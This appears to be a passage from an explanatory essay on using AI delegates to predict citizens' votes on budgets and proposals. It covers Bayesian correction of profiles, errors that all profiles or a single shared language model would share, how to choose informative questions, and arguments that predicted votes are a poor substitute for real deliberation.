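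In a second session, the agents bargained over votes, and one gave up the proposal its student cared about most. The student thought she had taught the agent what she believed but not how strongly. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (2025) proposes using such agents for real shareholders. It cites work by Small and colleagues in which language models accurately predicted people's votes on new statements from their earlier votes.

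### Errors that every profile shares

When the votes have to supply fewer bits, more of the answer comes from the prior. Four bits can select one of 16 complete budgets, but the hundreds of figures in each come from whoever wrote the profiles. If the surveys behind the profiles left out water mains, all 16 may give the mains no value, and the pipes would corrode even if voters chose the best profile.

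Votes can correct a prior that gives the true profile a low probability. In the fuel-duty example, a result of exactly 55% multiplies the odds for A by 7.4. A profile that started with a probability of one in a thousand would overtake its rival after four such votes, if the disturbances were unrelated. But a profile that nobody wrote starts at zero, and under Bayes' rule it stays there whatever the results.

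The system may even become more confident as the evidence against all its profiles grows. Suppose only 30% of voters had supported the higher duty. That result is far below both predictions, and three standard deviations below B's, but it is about 3,000 times as likely under B as under A. A system that started with even odds would therefore assign B a probability of 99.97%.

Delegates could share errors in the same way if they all ran on one language model. Suppose citizens are evenly split on a proposal, and the delegates vote correctly for 80% of its supporters but only 70% of its opponents. They would report 55% support, even if there were 20 million of them. One way to look for such a bias is to compare how the model votes by default with how it predicts that people with particular biographies would vote. *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) records both. If the predictions for very different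 people lean towards the model's default, that default is probably influencing them.

### Choosing what to ask

Well-chosen questions let a small number of votes do more to correct the prior. The most informative ones are those on which the profiles disagree most. With two equally likely profiles and the same 5-point disturbances, a referendum would carry this much information about which is right:

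| Support predicted by A | Support predicted by B | Average information (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 52% | 52% | 0 |
| 52% | 48% | 0.11 |
| 55% | 45% | 0.49 |
| 65% | 35% | 0.99 |

With 16 profiles, a good question is one where half predict clear support and half predict clear opposition. If the disturbances were small and unrelated, four such questions on one ballot paper could identify the right profile.

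This strategy never tests what all the profiles agree on, so it can't detect an error they share. Some questions should therefore be ones that every profile answers the same way, or that citizens propose. The system also needs a way to respond to unexpected results. Suppose it assigns a 1% probability to the possibility that neither A nor B is right and that any level of support is equally likely. After the 30% result, that probability rises to 19%, and after a second equally surprising result it reaches 72%. These results wouldn't show what citizens wanted, but they would give the system reason to stop relying on its profiles and ask.

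Whoever picks the questions can also decide which errors are found. Freedman used a language model and manual filtering to choose the questions in the simulation, and leaves better methods to future work. Freedman also warns that choices about questions, jurors and voting rules could make unrepresentative results look democratically legitimate. If the budget country let an independent body choose the questions, that body would need access to the system's profiles to see where the profiles agreed.

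### Predicted votes in place of real ones

Even accurate predictions might be a poor substitute for voting. Lazar and Manuali (2024) argue in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy* that relying on delegates would sacrifice much of what makes democracy valuable. A delegate extrapolates from the preferences a person already has, whereas citizens who argue with each other can change their minds and come to understand the other side. People can't develop civic virtue by leaving politics to a machine. Delegates' judgments may also vary less than those of the people they represent, which would weaken the collective intelligence that comes from many different minds.

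Lazar and Manuali's most practical argument is that people who lose a majority vote can see why they lost, which gives them some reason to accept the result. Losing to a prediction that nobody can inspect is much harder to accept. Lazar and Manuali would keep language models out of formal decisions and use them to help citizens find information, debate and hold leaders to account.

They concede that delegates might represent people more faithfully than politicians do, and that the experiment is worth running. Their objections are also weaker if predictions help prepare a vote instead of replacing it. The budget system could use delegates to find the few clauses where citizens probably disagree with it, and citizens could then debate and vote on those. Without predictions, the hundreds of other clauses would usually be decided with no public input.

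That reply depends on people having preferences to predict. The Stanford students often found they did not know what they thought. Sometimes they recognized a principle an agent proposed as their own, and sometimes they felt the agent was doing their thinking for them. The country could check how much this matters by inviting 400 randomly chosen citizens to debate a clause before voting on it. If the delegates had predicted 60% support and only 45% voted yes, the gap would be about six times the standard error, and the prediction would be a poor guide to what citizens want once they have thought about it.
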